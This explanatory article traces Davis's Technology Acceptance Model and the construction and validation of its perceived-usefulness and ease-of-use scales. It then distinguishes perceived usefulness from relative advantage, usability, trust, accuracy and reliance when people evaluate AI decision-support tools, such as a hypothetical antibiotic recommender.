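# Perceived Usefulness and Ease of Use as Measures of AI Decision-Support Tools

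## What the Technology Acceptance Model was built to explain

The Technology Acceptance Model (TAM) is a theory of why people use or ignore the computer systems their organisations offer them. It centres on perceived usefulness, the belief that a system would help a person do their job better, and perceived ease of use, the belief that it would take little effort to use. Fred Davis proposed the model in *A Technology Acceptance Model for Empirically Testing New End-User Information Systems* (1985), while he was a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and in 1989 he published two short questionnaires to measure these beliefs. Researchers now reword the questionnaires for AI decision-support tools, which give a prediction, recommendation or explanation to a person who makes the final decision.

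A hospital doctor is treating a patient with a serious infection. An AI tool recommends an antibiotic, the doctor reads the recommendation and prescribes, and a researcher then asks her whether the tool is useful. If she says yes, she is reporting a belief. A plan to consult the tool again next week is an intention, and actually consulting it is use. The quality of her decisions is a separate matter, which depends on whether her patients get the right antibiotic more often than they would have without the tool.

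Davis built the Technology Acceptance Model (TAM) to explain how people's beliefs about a technology lead them to use it, and he deliberately left out decision quality. A doctor may believe in an AI decision-support tool but never find time for it, or think little of it but open it daily because hospital policy requires it. A doctor who believes in the tool and uses it constantly may also prescribe worse because she follows it when it is wrong.

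### Systems that nobody used

The problem of unused computer systems was already old when Davis took it up. Keen (1975) observed in *A Clinical Approach to the Implementation of OR/MS/MIS Projects* that papers on computer-based decision aids routinely opened by lamenting that specialists built many more systems than managers used. There was evidence for this. One search through six years of an operations research journal found almost no sign that anyone had used the models in it. A 1973 survey of transport planning found spending of more than a million dollars a year on computer models, but the decision makers who had commissioned them seemed to make little use of even the models that worked. Researchers also disagreed on the causes. Keen cites a comparison of 14 studies that together named 140 factors in success or failure, 102 of which appeared in only one study.

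Davis narrowed the question to systems that staff operate themselves and can choose whether to use. Designers of such systems already tested prototypes on prospective users, but mostly they timed tasks and counted errors. These tests can show that one text editor is faster than another, but not whether anybody will choose to use either. The surest way to find out was to install the system and wait. That could take weeks, required a nearly finished product and disrupted the office, especially if management then withdrew a system that people had started to depend on.

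Davis wanted designers to be able to forecast whether people would accept a system. They would demonstrate a prototype in a brief session, measure how motivated the audience was to use it at work, and predict acceptance from the answers. The plan relied on the hypothesis that people lean toward or away from a system soon after seeing it, well before their behaviour shows it. Davis also ran an experiment with 40 MBA students and two business graphics programs to see whether a videotape could replace a hands-on trial. He concluded that videotape showed promise for judging usefulness, but that judging ease of use called for direct contact. A person can therefore rate a system's usefulness without having used it, as a doctor could after watching a colleague demonstrate a decision-support tool on another patient.

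### What Davis took from the theory of reasoned action

For an account of how belief turns into behaviour, Davis went to social psychology and the theory of reasoned action, which Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen had set out in full in 1975. In their theory, people act on their intentions. An intention has two sources: the person's attitude toward the act, and the subjective norm, which is the person's sense of whether people important to him or her think he or she should do it. In symbols:

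B ≈ BI = w₁A + w₂SN

Here B is the behaviour, BI the intention, A the attitude and SN the subjective norm. The weights w₁ and w₂ express how much attitude and social pressure count in the situation at hand. Attitude comes in turn from beliefs about consequences:

A = Σ bᵢeᵢ

Each bᵢ is how likely the person thinks consequence i is, and each eᵢ is how good or bad that consequence would be. Our doctor may think it very likely that the tool will catch a dangerous drug interaction, which is good, and fairly likely that it will lengthen the appointment, which is bad. Her attitude toward using the tool is the sum of the products bᵢeᵢ.

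Two parts of this theory were useful to designers. First, anything outside the person, including a computer system's features, can influence behaviour only through the person's beliefs and the other terms in the theory. Second, the attitude must be about the act itself. A doctor may admire the tool's engineering, but her view of using it on her own ward, with her own patients, better predicts what she will do. Fishbein and Ajzen wanted the questions to match the behaviour in target, action, context and time.

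Davis kept the chain from belief through attitude to behaviour but dropped much of the rest of Fishbein and Ajzen's model. He chose two beliefs in advance from earlier research, so that one model could serve for many systems, whereas Fishbein and Ajzen would have asked each group of people which consequences came to mind. He left out the evaluations eᵢ because rating scales have no fixed zero, so the product of two ratings has no interpretable size, and because both beliefs concerned desirable things. He dropped the subjective norm, reasoning that someone who has just seen a new prototype cannot yet know what colleagues or superiors think of it. He also dropped intention, which he regarded as the outcome of deliberation, because a few minutes after a demonstration a person has an attitude but probably no settled plan.

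These omissions make sense for a laboratory demonstration, but less so for a hospital where the head of department has strong opinions about the AI tool. Intention returned to the model within four years, when Davis, Bagozzi and Warshaw (1989), in *User Acceptance of Computer Technology*, followed 107 users over 14 weeks. They found no effect of subjective norms on intention, but *Technology Acceptance Model*, a review by Marikyan and Papagiannidis (2023), describes an extension from 2000 that restored social pressure to the model.

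### Two beliefs and four equations

Davis defined perceived usefulness as how far a person believes that using a given system "would enhance his or her job performance", and perceived ease of use as how far the person believes that using it would be "free of physical and mental effort". He considered usefulness much more inferential than ease of use, because people in a test session can feel how awkward a system is but must estimate what it would do for a job in which they have never used it.

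Four equations connect the beliefs to design and to use. X₁ to Xₙ are design features, each present or absent. The researcher estimates each weight, β, from data by regression, a method for separating the effect of one variable from the effects of others. ε is random error. Each equation has its own weights, even though the symbols are the same.

1. EOU = Σ βᵢXᵢ + ε. Perceived ease of use (EOU) depends on the design features.
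2. USEF = Σ βᵢXᵢ + βₙ₊₁EOU + ε. Perceived usefulness (USEF) depends on the design features and also on perceived ease of use.
3. ATT = β₁EOU + β₂USEF + ε. Attitude toward using the system (ATT) depends on the two beliefs.
4. USE = β₁ATT + ε. Actual use (USE) depends on attitude.

If the makers of the antibiotic tool add a page of reasons to every recommendation, users may see the tool as more useful but also harder to use, because there is more to read. The parent theory adds these two beliefs together, so the effects could cancel out and lead the designers to wrongly conclude that the page made no difference. This was one of Davis's reasons for keeping the beliefs separate.

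Ease of use appears in the second equation because operating a system is part of the job. If the doctor spends four of her fifteen minutes with a patient getting a recommendation from the tool, a version that takes one minute gives her three more for the patient. That makes the tool more useful to her even though the advice is identical. Better advice does not make the tool easier to use in the same way, since it does not reduce the number of clicks. But Davis assumed the absence of a reverse effect rather than testing it. He specified a model without feedback loops and fixed that effect at zero, so he could not have learned from his data whether people who value a system come to see it as easy. None of the earlier studies in his review had examined the link between the two beliefs.

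Davis's survey of 100 people who used electronic mail and a file editor at work supported only one part of the second equation. Ease of use had a weight of 0.63 on usefulness, but once Davis controlled for ease of use, which of the two systems people were rating had no significant effect. He suspected that the systems were too similar in usefulness because the respondents had already accepted both. The fourth equation proved incomplete. Usefulness had a direct effect of 0.44 on reported use, beyond its effect through attitude, while attitude's own effect was 0.21. Davis reasoned that because employers reward performance, people may use a system they expect to improve their performance even if they feel little enthusiasm for it. He recommended adding a permanent direct link from usefulness to use.

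### Turning a belief into a number

Researchers cannot observe a belief directly, so they use numbers to represent it in the equations. An item is one questionnaire statement that a respondent rates, for instance on a seven-point range from disagreement to agreement. A scale is a set of items whose ratings the researcher combines into one score. Davis wanted several items per belief because any single statement carries some irrelevant meaning. The doctor might disagree that the tool saves her time only because the hospital network is slow. Such effects tend to cancel out across several differently worded statements.

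Reliability is how consistently the items of a scale measure the same thing. Davis treated each observed rating as a true score plus random error, X = T + e, and reliability as the proportion of the variation in X that comes from T. Researchers usually report it as Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 as the random error shrinks. Davis aimed for an alpha of 0.80.

A score is valid if it measures what the researcher says it measures and supports the researcher's conclusion. A reliable score is not necessarily valid. If doctors give the tool top marks on every item out of politeness to the person who demonstrated it, their answers will be consistent but will measure politeness. Davis was concerned with this kind of distortion and with scales that measure a related idea by mistake. Even a scale free of both faults is a valid measure only of what doctors believe about the tool, and its scores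 can be poor evidence of how the tool affects their prescribing.

Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, from −1 (one rises exactly as the other falls) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (both rise and fall exactly together). Davis and colleagues found a correlation of 0.35 between people's intentions after a one-hour introduction to a system and their use of it 14 weeks later. Squaring that figure gives the share of variation the two have in common, about 12 per cent, so intentions were related to later use, but only loosely.

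### Where the idea of usefulness came from

The idea that expected performance drives use predates Davis. In 1975 Schultz and Slevin published a questionnaire on managers' attitudes to management science models, and tested a revised version on 94 managers whose company was introducing a computer forecasting model. They sorted the 67 items into seven groups, putting together items that people tended to answer alike. One group concerned the model's effect on the manager's own job performance, and Davis judged this almost identical to his definition of usefulness.

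In a 1979 study, Robey gave the same questionnaire to 66 salespeople and compared their answers with company records, rather than their own recollections, of how much each had used a computerised record-keeping system. The performance items correlated with use more strongly than any other group of items, at 0.79 and 0.76 on two measures of use, which is remarkably high for attitude research. But the salespeople already had the system, so using it heavily may have led them to think well of it, which would produce the same correlation.

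Two lines of psychological research gave reasons why beliefs about usefulness and ease of use should matter. Marikyan and Papagiannidis trace both beliefs in Davis's model to Albert Bandura's work on self-efficacy, a person's confidence that they can carry out the actions a task requires. Ease of use resembles self-efficacy, while usefulness resembles what Bandura called an outcome judgement, the expectation that an action will bring a good result. A doctor can believe that a tool would improve her choice of antibiotic and still doubt that she could ever learn to use it.

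The other line was research by Payne and Johnson on how people choose a way of making a decision by weighing the expected benefit, such as a more accurate choice, against the effort required. Davis drew on this work to interpret his survey, in which ease of use had influenced attitude almost entirely through usefulness. He suggested that when people judge a system's usefulness, they may already have subtracted the effort of using it. If he was right, a tool's usefulness rating can rise because the tool has become easier to use, even if its advice has not improved.

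### The step that Davis left out

Davis acknowledged that organisations buy systems to improve performance, but he argued for studying use because a system brings no gains if people decline to use it. He therefore confined the dissertation to the link from design to use, "leaving the use-performance issue aside for the moment". His diagram of earlier research places performance outside the model, at the end of arrows that TAM does not include. In much of the earlier laboratory work, experimenters measured performance through profits and costs in simulated business decisions, but they generally made everyone use the system and so learned little about who would have chosen to use it.

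The definition of usefulness refers to performance, but none of the four equations includes a measure of it. A large weight on USEF shows that people who expect a system to help them tend to use it more, and the weight could be just as large if all of those expectations were mistaken.

Davis's own review contained signs that people's ratings of a system could differ from how well they performed with it. In a 1981 experiment by Lucas, executives ran a simulated whisky-importing firm. Those who saw on-screen graphs rated the output as less useful than those who saw on-screen tables, yet they understood the problem better and their decisions were no worse. In 1983, Poller and Garter compared two styles of text editing and found that people were slower and made more errors with the style they found easier. Davis took this second result to suggest that perceived ease might be unrelated to ease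 measured by the time a task takes.

He returned to this at the end of the dissertation, where his topics for future research included whether the gains people expect predict the gains they get, and whether users could believe they are more productive when the productivity data don't show it. He thought the main obstacle was that performance in an organisation is hard to define and measure. This is less of a problem for the doctor prescribing an antibiotic, because a laboratory culture can often show afterwards which drugs would have worked.

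## How the usefulness and ease-of-use scales were made and tested

Davis needed a way to measure each belief in his model, so he first looked for an existing questionnaire. The performance items that Robey had given to salespeople were closest to what he needed. Their reliability of 0.81 met his target of 0.80, but nobody had validated them, and some concerned how visible a person's performance was. Ginzberg's two items on the importance of a system had a reliability of only 0.59. Most other researchers had used a single question or had not reported how well their questions worked, so Davis wrote his own items.

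### Fourteen statements for each belief

Guided by his two definitions, Davis collected statements from 37 publications on information systems and on how people work with machines. Ideally, a researcher would draw statements at random from a list of every statement that could express a belief, but nobody can write such a list for usefulness, so he used published research as a substitute. He preferred this to interviewing users because the publications covered many systems and workplaces, while interviews would have reflected one group of people and a few systems. Half of the usefulness statements came at least partly from Schultz and Slevin's questionnaire for managers.

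He settled on 14 statements per belief by working backwards from the reliability he wanted. Adding items raises reliability, and the Spearman–Brown formula estimates by how much:

α = kα′ / [1 + (k − 1)α′]

Here α′ is the reliability of an existing scale, k is how many times longer the new scale will be, and α is its expected reliability. Tripling Ginzberg's two items to six of the same kind would give an expected reliability of 3 × 0.59 / (1 + 2 × 0.59), or 0.81. Davis applied the formula to twelve scales from three earlier studies and concluded that he needed ten items for each belief. He wrote four extra items for each so that he could discard the worst.

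All the statements used electronic mail as the example. The usefulness statements covered speed, productivity, quality of work, control over work and the system's importance to the job. The ease-of-use statements included confusion, frustration, mental effort, errors and how often a person had to look in the manual.

### Sorting the cards

Davis then checked whether other people understood the statements as he did. He recruited 15 experienced computer users at MIT's business school: five secretaries, five graduate students and five professional staff. For each belief, he gave them 13 cards with one statement on each. He left out the fourteenth statement, that the system was useful or easy to use overall, because it nearly repeated the name of the belief.

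The participants read the definition and ranked the cards by how well each statement matched it. A low rank suggested that a statement did not belong. The participants then sorted the same cards into about three to five piles of similar meaning. Davis used the piles to find where several statements overlapped in meaning and where he had too few.

The three highest-ranked usefulness statements concerned effectiveness on the job, job performance and the quality of work. Davis dropped the four lowest-ranked statements, including one about how difficult the job would be without electronic mail and another that read "Using electronic mail saves me time". Dropping the time-saving statement lost little, because 13 of the 15 people had put it in the same pile as a statement about finishing tasks more quickly. Restoring the overall statement brought the scale to ten statements.

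The ease-of-use statements needed more changes. Davis removed six, including three about making errors, recovering from errors and unexpected system behaviour, which had low ranks and were not grouped with any other statements. He also noticed that the statements about manuals, guidance and remembering procedures seemed to share an unstated theme of learning to use the system, so he wrote two new ones about how easy the system was to learn and how much effort it took to become skilful. The overall statement again brought the total to ten.

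The exercise showed only that 15 people at one university thought the statements fitted Davis's definitions. They were judging what the statements meant, not evaluating a system.

### From ten items to six

Davis next tested the scales in a survey at IBM Canada's development laboratory in Toronto. He gave the questionnaire to 120 employees and got 112 back the next day. Of these respondents, 109 rated electronic mail and 76 rated XEDIT, a program for editing files. The abstract of his dissertation gives the number surveyed as 100, apparently rounded, since the chapter on the survey gives 112. The larger figure also agrees with *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology* (Davis, 1989), which reports two studies with 152 users in all, the 112 from the survey plus the 40 MBA students from his experiment with graphics programs.

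Across the two systems, the ten usefulness items had a reliability of 0.97 and the ten ease-of-use items 0.91. Davis tested validity with a method that Campbell and Fiske had proposed in 1959. If an item measures the usefulness of electronic mail, answers to it should correlate strongly with answers to the other usefulness items about electronic mail (convergent validity) and less with answers about the file editor (discriminant validity). Correlations among the usefulness items for the same system ranged from 0.54 to 0.93. Davis made 1,800 comparisons for each scale to check that same-system correlations were higher than cross-system ones. He found no exceptions to this pattern for usefulness and 58 for ease of use.

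These comparisons between electronic mail and a file editor do not test whether people distinguish usefulness from ease of use. For that, Davis also reports high factorial validity in the 1989 article, meaning that the usefulness items formed one group and the ease-of-use items another, as he intended.

Davis traced the exceptions to the negative wording of half the ease-of-use items, such as "I find it cumbersome to use the electronic mail system." For electronic mail, the five negative items had a reliability of 0.73, compared with 0.92 for the five positive ones. Textbooks recommend mixing positive and negative items so that the bias of people who agree with everything cancels out, but here the negative items seemed to add bias. When Davis removed them, the correlation between people's ease-of-use scores for the two systems fell from 0.22 to 0.10, which suggested that part of the correlation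 came from how people respond to negative statements rather than from their views of the systems.

Davis kept the positively worded ease-of-use items and made a sixth by changing "rigid and inflexible" to "flexible". This improved the statistics but removed a safeguard against respondents agreeing only to be polite. The usefulness scale never had that safeguard because all its items were positively worded from the start.

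To shorten the usefulness scale, Davis correlated each item with the sum of the other nine. He kept the five with the highest correlations and added the item on overall usefulness. The final six items cover working more quickly, job performance, productivity, effectiveness, making the job easier and overall usefulness. The published ease-of-use items cover whether the system is easy to learn, easy to control, clear and understandable, flexible, easy to become skilful at and easy to use overall. The item on becoming skilful replaced one in the dissertation's version on remembering how to perform tasks.

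This way of choosing favours items that resemble one another. One item it eliminated was "Using electronic mail improves the quality of the work I do," which had ranked third of 13 for its fit to the definition, and no item in the final scale mentions quality. Davis could defend the omission because 11 of his 15 card sorters had put that item in the same pile as effectiveness, so the remaining items may well cover quality. The omission perhaps mattered little for office software in 1985, but a doctor choosing antibiotics can become quicker without choosing any better.

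### Scoring the answers

Suppose three doctors rate the antibiotic tool on the six usefulness items, with 7 for the strongest agreement. (Davis's survey form used 1 for "strongly agree", so anyone comparing scores across studies has to check the direction of the scale.) The ratings below are invented. Doctor A is the doctor from the earlier example.

| The tool... | Doctor A | Doctor B | Doctor C | Variance |
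|---|---|---|---|---|
| lets me work more quickly | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4.00 |
| improves my job performance | 6 | 2 | 5 | 4.33 |
| increases my productivity | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1.00 |
| makes me more effective | 6 | 3 | 4 | 2.33 |
| makes my job easier | 5 | 2 | 5 | 3.00 |
| is useful in my job | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4.00 |
| **Total** | 34 | 14 | 26 | 101.33 |
| **Score (total ÷ 6)** | 5.67 | 2.33 | 4.33 | |

Doctor A's score is the mean of her six ratings, 34 ÷ 6, or 5.67. She therefore believes fairly strongly that the tool helps her.

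Her ratings alone have no reliability, because Cronbach's alpha depends on how a group of people differ. The last column gives the variance of each row, a measure of how widely the three doctors' ratings are spread. If the six items had nothing in common, the variance of the totals would simply equal the sum of the item variances, which is 18.67. If people who rate one item highly also rate the others highly, the totals spread much further apart, as they do here. For k items,

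α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of item variances / variance of totals)

With these numbers, α = 6/5 × (1 − 18.67/101.33), or 0.98. Davis also reported 0.98 for his six usefulness items, and 0.94 for his six ease-of-use items.

An alpha of 0.98 means that almost all the variation in these totals comes from something the six items share. A researcher can therefore be fairly confident that Doctor A ranks above Doctor C on whatever the items have in common. But alpha does not show whether either doctor is right about the tool. If all three doctors had overrated it by one point on every item, subtracting that point would leave every variance in the table unchanged, and alpha would still be 0.98.

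### Why similar wording raises reliability

A reliability of 0.98 is also far above Davis's target. He had quoted a standard textbook as saying that going much beyond 0.80 often wastes time and money. If the six items are interchangeable, the Spearman–Brown formula implies that each has a reliability of about 0.89 on its own. One item would therefore have passed Davis's target, and the other five add little new information. The same calculation for ease of use gives about 0.72 per item.

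Much of this overlap arises because the items have similar meanings. Someone who agrees that a tool increases her productivity can hardly deny that it is useful in her job, whatever the tool is. *Identifying Semantic Similarity for UX Items from Established Questionnaires Using ChatGPT-4* (2024) explains that people should give very similar answers to user experience questionnaire items that are close in meaning, so those items will correlate highly. Items that differ in meaning can also correlate for other reasons, so similarity in meaning is only part of the explanation.

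Researchers can now estimate how large a part it is. *semanticfa* (2026), which introduces software for analysing questionnaires from their text, reviews a study in which Hommel and Arslan trained a language model to use the wording of items to predict how answers to them would correlate. On items the model had not seen, its predictions correlated 0.59 with the real correlations between single items and 0.84 with those between whole scales, after an adjustment for sampling error.

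According to *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026), Gefen and Larsen partly replicated the Technology Acceptance Model in 2017 with latent semantic analysis, a technique that estimates how close two pieces of text are in meaning. Some of the links between the beliefs in the model may therefore reflect how English speakers use words such as "useful" and "easy", as well as anything particular to a computer system. One of the six usefulness items contains the word "easier".

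Sceptics can overstate how much the wording of the items explains. Words may be related in meaning because the things they describe occur together, and easy tools may really be more useful. Wording also doesn't determine how high the ratings are. Two doctors may each answer the six items consistently because the items are similar in meaning, but that similarity doesn't explain why one answers 6 and the other 2. A high alpha is therefore weak evidence that a scale measures something important, but the differences between people's scores still need an explanation.

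### How the scores related to use

Davis's main evidence that the scores mattered was their correlation with use. In the IBM survey, people reported how often they used each system and for how many hours a week, because Davis could not get computer logs. In the study of graphics programs, the participants had no such history to report, so they predicted how much they would use each program in future. Davis found these correlations:

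| | Current use, self-reported (112 users) | Future use, self-predicted (40 participants) |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived usefulness | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Perceived ease of use | 0.45 | 0.59 |

Squaring the correlations shows that usefulness shared about 40 per cent of its variation with reported use and 72 per cent with predicted use. For ease of use, the shares were 20 and 35 per cent. The higher figures for predicted use, which come from the second study, are not necessarily better evidence, because people's predictions about their own behaviour are closer to beliefs than to actual use.

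In both studies, usefulness correlated with use more strongly than ease of use did, and the gap was wider in the regressions. In the survey, ease of use and usefulness correlated with each other at roughly 0.63. If ease of use affected use only by making a system seem more useful, its correlation with use should be about the product of the two links, 0.63 × 0.63, or 0.40. The actual correlation was 0.45, so any separate effect would be small. Davis estimated that effect in his dissertation, using an equation that also included attitude and usefulness, and found a weight of 0.09, too small to distinguish from zero.

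He concluded that ease of use may be a cause of usefulness rather than a second, parallel cause of use. Ease of use still had a substantial effect on use in his model. With direct and indirect effects combined, its effect was 0.39, nearly all of it through usefulness, compared with 0.58 for usefulness itself.

People who find a system useful may both use it more and come to regard it as easy. The expected correlation between ease and use would still be 0.63 × 0.63, and almost none of it would remain after controlling for usefulness. A survey taken at one moment cannot distinguish this explanation from the one Davis assumed when he specified his model, that ease of use makes a system seem more useful.

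### Fourteen weeks of use

A study that follows people over time can at least show whether beliefs come before use. Davis and colleagues measured their users' intentions after the one-hour introduction and again 14 weeks later. The first measurement came before the use it predicted, and the two had a correlation of 0.35. By the end of the period, the correlation between intention and use had risen to 0.63, which means they shared about 40 per cent of their variation.

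The later figure is weaker evidence that intentions predict use, because people who have used a system for 14 weeks are likely to describe their habits when asked about their plans. The 0.35 figure is more relevant to a hospital that wants to know before buying a tool whether its doctors will use it, since the hospital is in the same position as the researchers after the first hour.

Perceived usefulness strongly influenced people's intentions to use a system, and by the end it explained more than half of the variation in them. Ease of use had a small effect that shrank over time, perhaps because a system's early awkwardness no longer puts people off once they have learned it. People may also gradually come to include the effort of using a system in their judgement of its usefulness, as Davis had suggested after his survey. Either way, the result of a questionnaire depends on when people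 answer it. Doctors who rate an AI tool after a demonstration may give its ease of use more weight than they would once they use it every day.

Attitude accounted for only part of the effect of perceived usefulness and ease of use on intention, which is consistent with the direct link from usefulness that Davis had already recommended.

### Other users and other software

Davis had taken part in all of this work and had developed the scales on employees of a single laboratory. Adams, Nelson and Todd (1992), in *Perceived Usefulness, Ease of Use, and Usage of Information Technology*, tested them on new people and new software. In their first study, 118 people from ten organisations rated voice mail and electronic mail. The variety of workplaces made it harder to get consistent answers across the items in each scale. It was also harder to distinguish the two technologies by their ratings, since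 people might well think of both kinds of message in the same way.

In the second study, 73 people rated three popular programs: WordPerfect for documents, Lotus 1-2-3 for spreadsheets and Harvard Graphics for charts. Adams and colleagues expected all three to get high ratings for both usefulness and ease of use, so there was again little room for the ratings to differ. They concluded from the two studies that both scales were reliable and valid.

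The link between the two beliefs and use was less stable. Adams and colleagues estimated it with structural equation modelling, which infers each belief from the answers to several items and estimates all the links in a model together. For voice mail and electronic mail, usefulness was an important determinant of use, as Davis had found. For the three programs, the results were mixed, and ease of use seemed to matter as well. Adams and colleagues tried to explain this by the different conditions under which people used the software. If they were right, the relative weight of the two beliefs depends on the setting, and Davis's figures can't be applied to an AI tool in a hospital without new measurements.

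Segars and Grover (1993), in *Re-Examining Perceived Ease of Use and Usefulness*, doubted that the conditions of use explained everything. They pointed out that the 1992 model had fitted the data poorly and that the strength of the effects varied both within and between the two studies. They argued that researchers should re-examine the scales before drawing conclusions about use, and did so themselves with confirmatory factor analysis. In this method, the researcher specifies in advance which items belong to which belief, calculates the correlations this arrangement would produce, and compares them with the correlations in the data. A large mismatch means that some items do not belong where the researcher put them.

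Reducing six answers to one score can hide differences between them. Davis's card sorters put speed and productivity in one pile, and effectiveness, job performance and quality in another. Among people rating office software, answers to the two kinds of item were correlated, so the mean hid very little. A doctor who thinks an AI tool makes her faster but no more effective might give it 7 for both speed and productivity, 3 for both effectiveness and job performance, and 5 for the other two items. Her score would be 5, the same as that of a colleague who answered 5 to everything.

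## How perceived usefulness differs from trust, satisfaction and reliance

When a doctor rates an AI tool highly, she may be thinking of how often it is right, how pleasant it is to use, or how it compares with the reference book she had before. Goodhue (1995), in *Understanding User Evaluations of Information Systems*, argued that user ratings are a measurement technique rather than a single theoretical idea, and that researchers had used them to measure many things. So two studies can both report that users accepted a tool even though they measured different beliefs. Another concept is distinct from perceived usefulness if a person can consistently rate a tool high on one and low on the other.

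### Better than what came before

Relative advantage comes from research on how innovations spread. In *Development of an Instrument to Measure the Perceptions of Adopting an Information Technology Innovation*, Moore and Benbasat (1991) included it in a questionnaire and defined it as the degree to which people see an innovation as better than its precursor. A doctor who believes that an AI tool improves her prescribing, but no more than the hospital's printed guideline did, would see the tool as useful but as having no relative advantage.

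Moore and Benbasat's items, which they adapted from Davis's, do not capture this difference. None mentions a precursor. Four of the five measure the same things as his: speed, effectiveness, productivity and making the job easier. The other concerns quality of work, which Davis had dropped. *Reexamining Relative Advantage and Perceived Usefulness* criticises the habit of treating the two notions as identical, because people with several similar systems available are usually deciding which one to use, not whether to use one.

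Venkatesh, Morris and colleagues (2003), in *User Acceptance of Information Technology*, merged perceived usefulness, relative advantage and three similar ideas into performance expectancy, the belief that using a system will help a person do their job better. Their Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT) includes three other influences: effort expectancy (which corresponds to ease of use), social influence, and facilitating conditions such as technical support. The eight earlier models that UTAUT combined explained between 17 and 53 per cent of the variation in people's intentions to use a system. UTAUT explained about 70 per cent, partly because it let the strength of each influence vary with age, gender, experience and whether use was voluntary.

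Performance expectancy is defined almost the same way as perceived usefulness, but it combines broader ideas. One of them, outcome expectations, includes questionnaire items about promotion and pay rises. A doctor might expect to be promoted for using the tool her head of department bought, yet doubt that it improves her prescribing.

### Easy to use, or satisfying

Researchers often measure usability with the System Usability Scale, which John Brooke developed at Digital Equipment Corporation in 1986. People rate ten statements about matters such as complexity, consistency and the need for technical support, and the researcher converts the ratings to a score from 0 to 100. MeasuringU's *Measuring Usefulness* points out that several of Davis's ease-of-use items are identical or very similar to Brooke's, and recommends using Brooke's scale instead. That may be good advice for measuring ease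 of use, but none of the ten statements mentions job performance, so a doctor who never treats infections could give the antibiotic tool a perfect score.

Satisfaction can refer to a whole system or to part of it, such as its explanations. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) defines explanation satisfaction as how far users feel they understand the AI system being explained to them. A doctor may be fully satisfied with a tool's explanation because she can follow why it recommended a drug, and still have no use for the recommendation. She may also find a tool useful even if it gives no reasons. Hoffman and colleagues hypothesise that satisfying explanations help people understand a system, which in turn helps them trust it appropriately and perform well with it. They recommend measuring satisfaction, understanding, trust and performance separately, since a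 satisfying explanation could leave performance unchanged.

### Trust, accuracy and reliance

*Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (Miller, 2022) uses a definition in which a person trusts a machine if she believes it will do what it is supposed to do in a given context and accepts being vulnerable to its actions. The doctor trusts the antibiotic tool, by this definition, if she believes it will recommend a drug that works and is willing to prescribe what it recommends, knowing that a mistake could harm her patient.

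An experienced doctor can trust the tool in this sense and still find it useless. It is nearly always right, and she would prescribe what it recommends without checking, but it keeps recommending the drug she has already chosen. A junior doctor may distrust a tool that often makes mistakes but find it useful because it reminds her of drugs she had forgotten, and she checks each one herself.

These two cases also show how usefulness differs from perceived accuracy, a person's belief about how often the tool is right. Hoffman and colleagues review a 2003 questionnaire by Adams, Bruyn and Houde that has separate questions on whether an automated tool is useful, reliable, accurate, understandable, likeable and easy to use. A researcher can then see that the experienced doctor rates the tool high for accuracy and low for usefulness.

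In practice, people who trust a technology also tend to find it useful. Choung, David and Ross (2022), in *Trust in AI and Its Role in the Acceptance of AI Technologies*, surveyed college students about voice assistants and a representative sample of Americans about smart technologies. In both surveys, trust was indirectly related to people's intention to use the technology, through perceived usefulness and attitude. This fits the idea that people find a technology more useful if they can count on it, but finding it useful could also lead them to trust it. Both surveys were also about consumer products, which people seldom use for decisions as serious as prescribing a drug.

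Reliance is how far a person's decisions follow the AI's advice, so it is a behaviour rather than a belief. Miller distinguishes perceived trust, which people report in a questionnaire, from demonstrated trust, which they show by relying on a machine. He cites experiments in which the two did not match. In one type of experiment, participants get to know a machine and then, without seeing its answer, choose whether to do the next task themselves or let the machine do it. If they saw the answer, they might accept it simply because they agreed with it.

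A doctor at the end of a long shift may follow a tool's advice even though she thinks the tool adds nothing, because overriding it takes time. She may also find a tool useful without relying on it, if an odd recommendation makes her reconsider the case and choose a drug that neither she nor the tool had first suggested. An experienced doctor may prescribe what the tool recommends almost every time without relying on it, because she would have chosen the same drugs anyway.

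| Notion | Typical item or measure | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived usefulness | "Makes me more effective" | She thinks she would do the job equally well without the tool |
| Relative advantage | "Improves the quality of the work I do" | She thinks the old guideline was as good |
| Performance expectancy | "Useful in my job" | She expects no gain at work from using it |
| Usability | "I thought the system was easy to use" | She needs technical help to operate it |
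| Explanation satisfaction | "This explanation seems complete" | She still cannot see why it chose the drug |
| Trust | "I am wary of the tool" (reversed) | She would not prescribe on its word |
| Perceived accuracy | "How accurately does it work?" | She believes it is often wrong |
| Reliance | Share of decisions that follow the advice | Her decisions would be the same without it |

### A trust scale under another name

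In *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System*, Solans, Beretta and colleagues (2022) had people play an online game about drilling for oil. Players had 25 clicks on each of three maps to find as much oil as possible with the least environmental harm. Some received drilling recommendations from an AI tool with high, medium or low accuracy, while 27 others played without it. Those who had used the tool then completed a survey. Solans and colleagues call it a "technology acceptance survey" and credit it to Hoffman and colleagues, who had published essentially the same eight items as a trust scale.

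Five items are about trust: whether the player is confident that the tool works well, finds it predictable and reliable, feels safe relying on it, and is wary of it. The other three cover whether the tool performs better than a novice, whether it works quickly, and whether the player likes using it for decisions. None covers whether the tool helped the player make better decisions.

The item about speed looks most like one of Davis's, but it concerns the tool's speed rather than the player's. Players averaged 55 seconds per map with the tool and 37 seconds without it. They could truthfully agree that the tool worked very quickly even though they took about 50% longer when they used it.

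The item about novices can also give a misleading impression of usefulness. People playing without assistance had median scores per click of 80, 66 and 61 on the easy, medium and hard maps. The most accurate version of the tool, playing alone, scored 69, 65 and 60, yet players who had the tool scored 88, 71 and 62. The unassisted group was small and the gain on the hard map was only one point, but the tool seems to have helped people who were better at the game than it was. A player could therefore be right to say that the tool was useful but did not outperform a novice.

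Most players' survey totals fell between 20 and 30 out of 40, and the medians for the three levels of accuracy were less than five points apart. Where players drilled varied much more with the tool's accuracy. With the low-accuracy tool, they drilled about as far from the recommended cell as if they had chosen at random. With the more accurate versions they drilled closer, although some of this may be agreement rather than reliance, since a good tool points to oil that players may already have found. Solans and colleagues were surprised that players who had apparently ignored the poor tool still expressed moderate acceptance of it, and suggested that users may be unable to detect a malfunctioning system.

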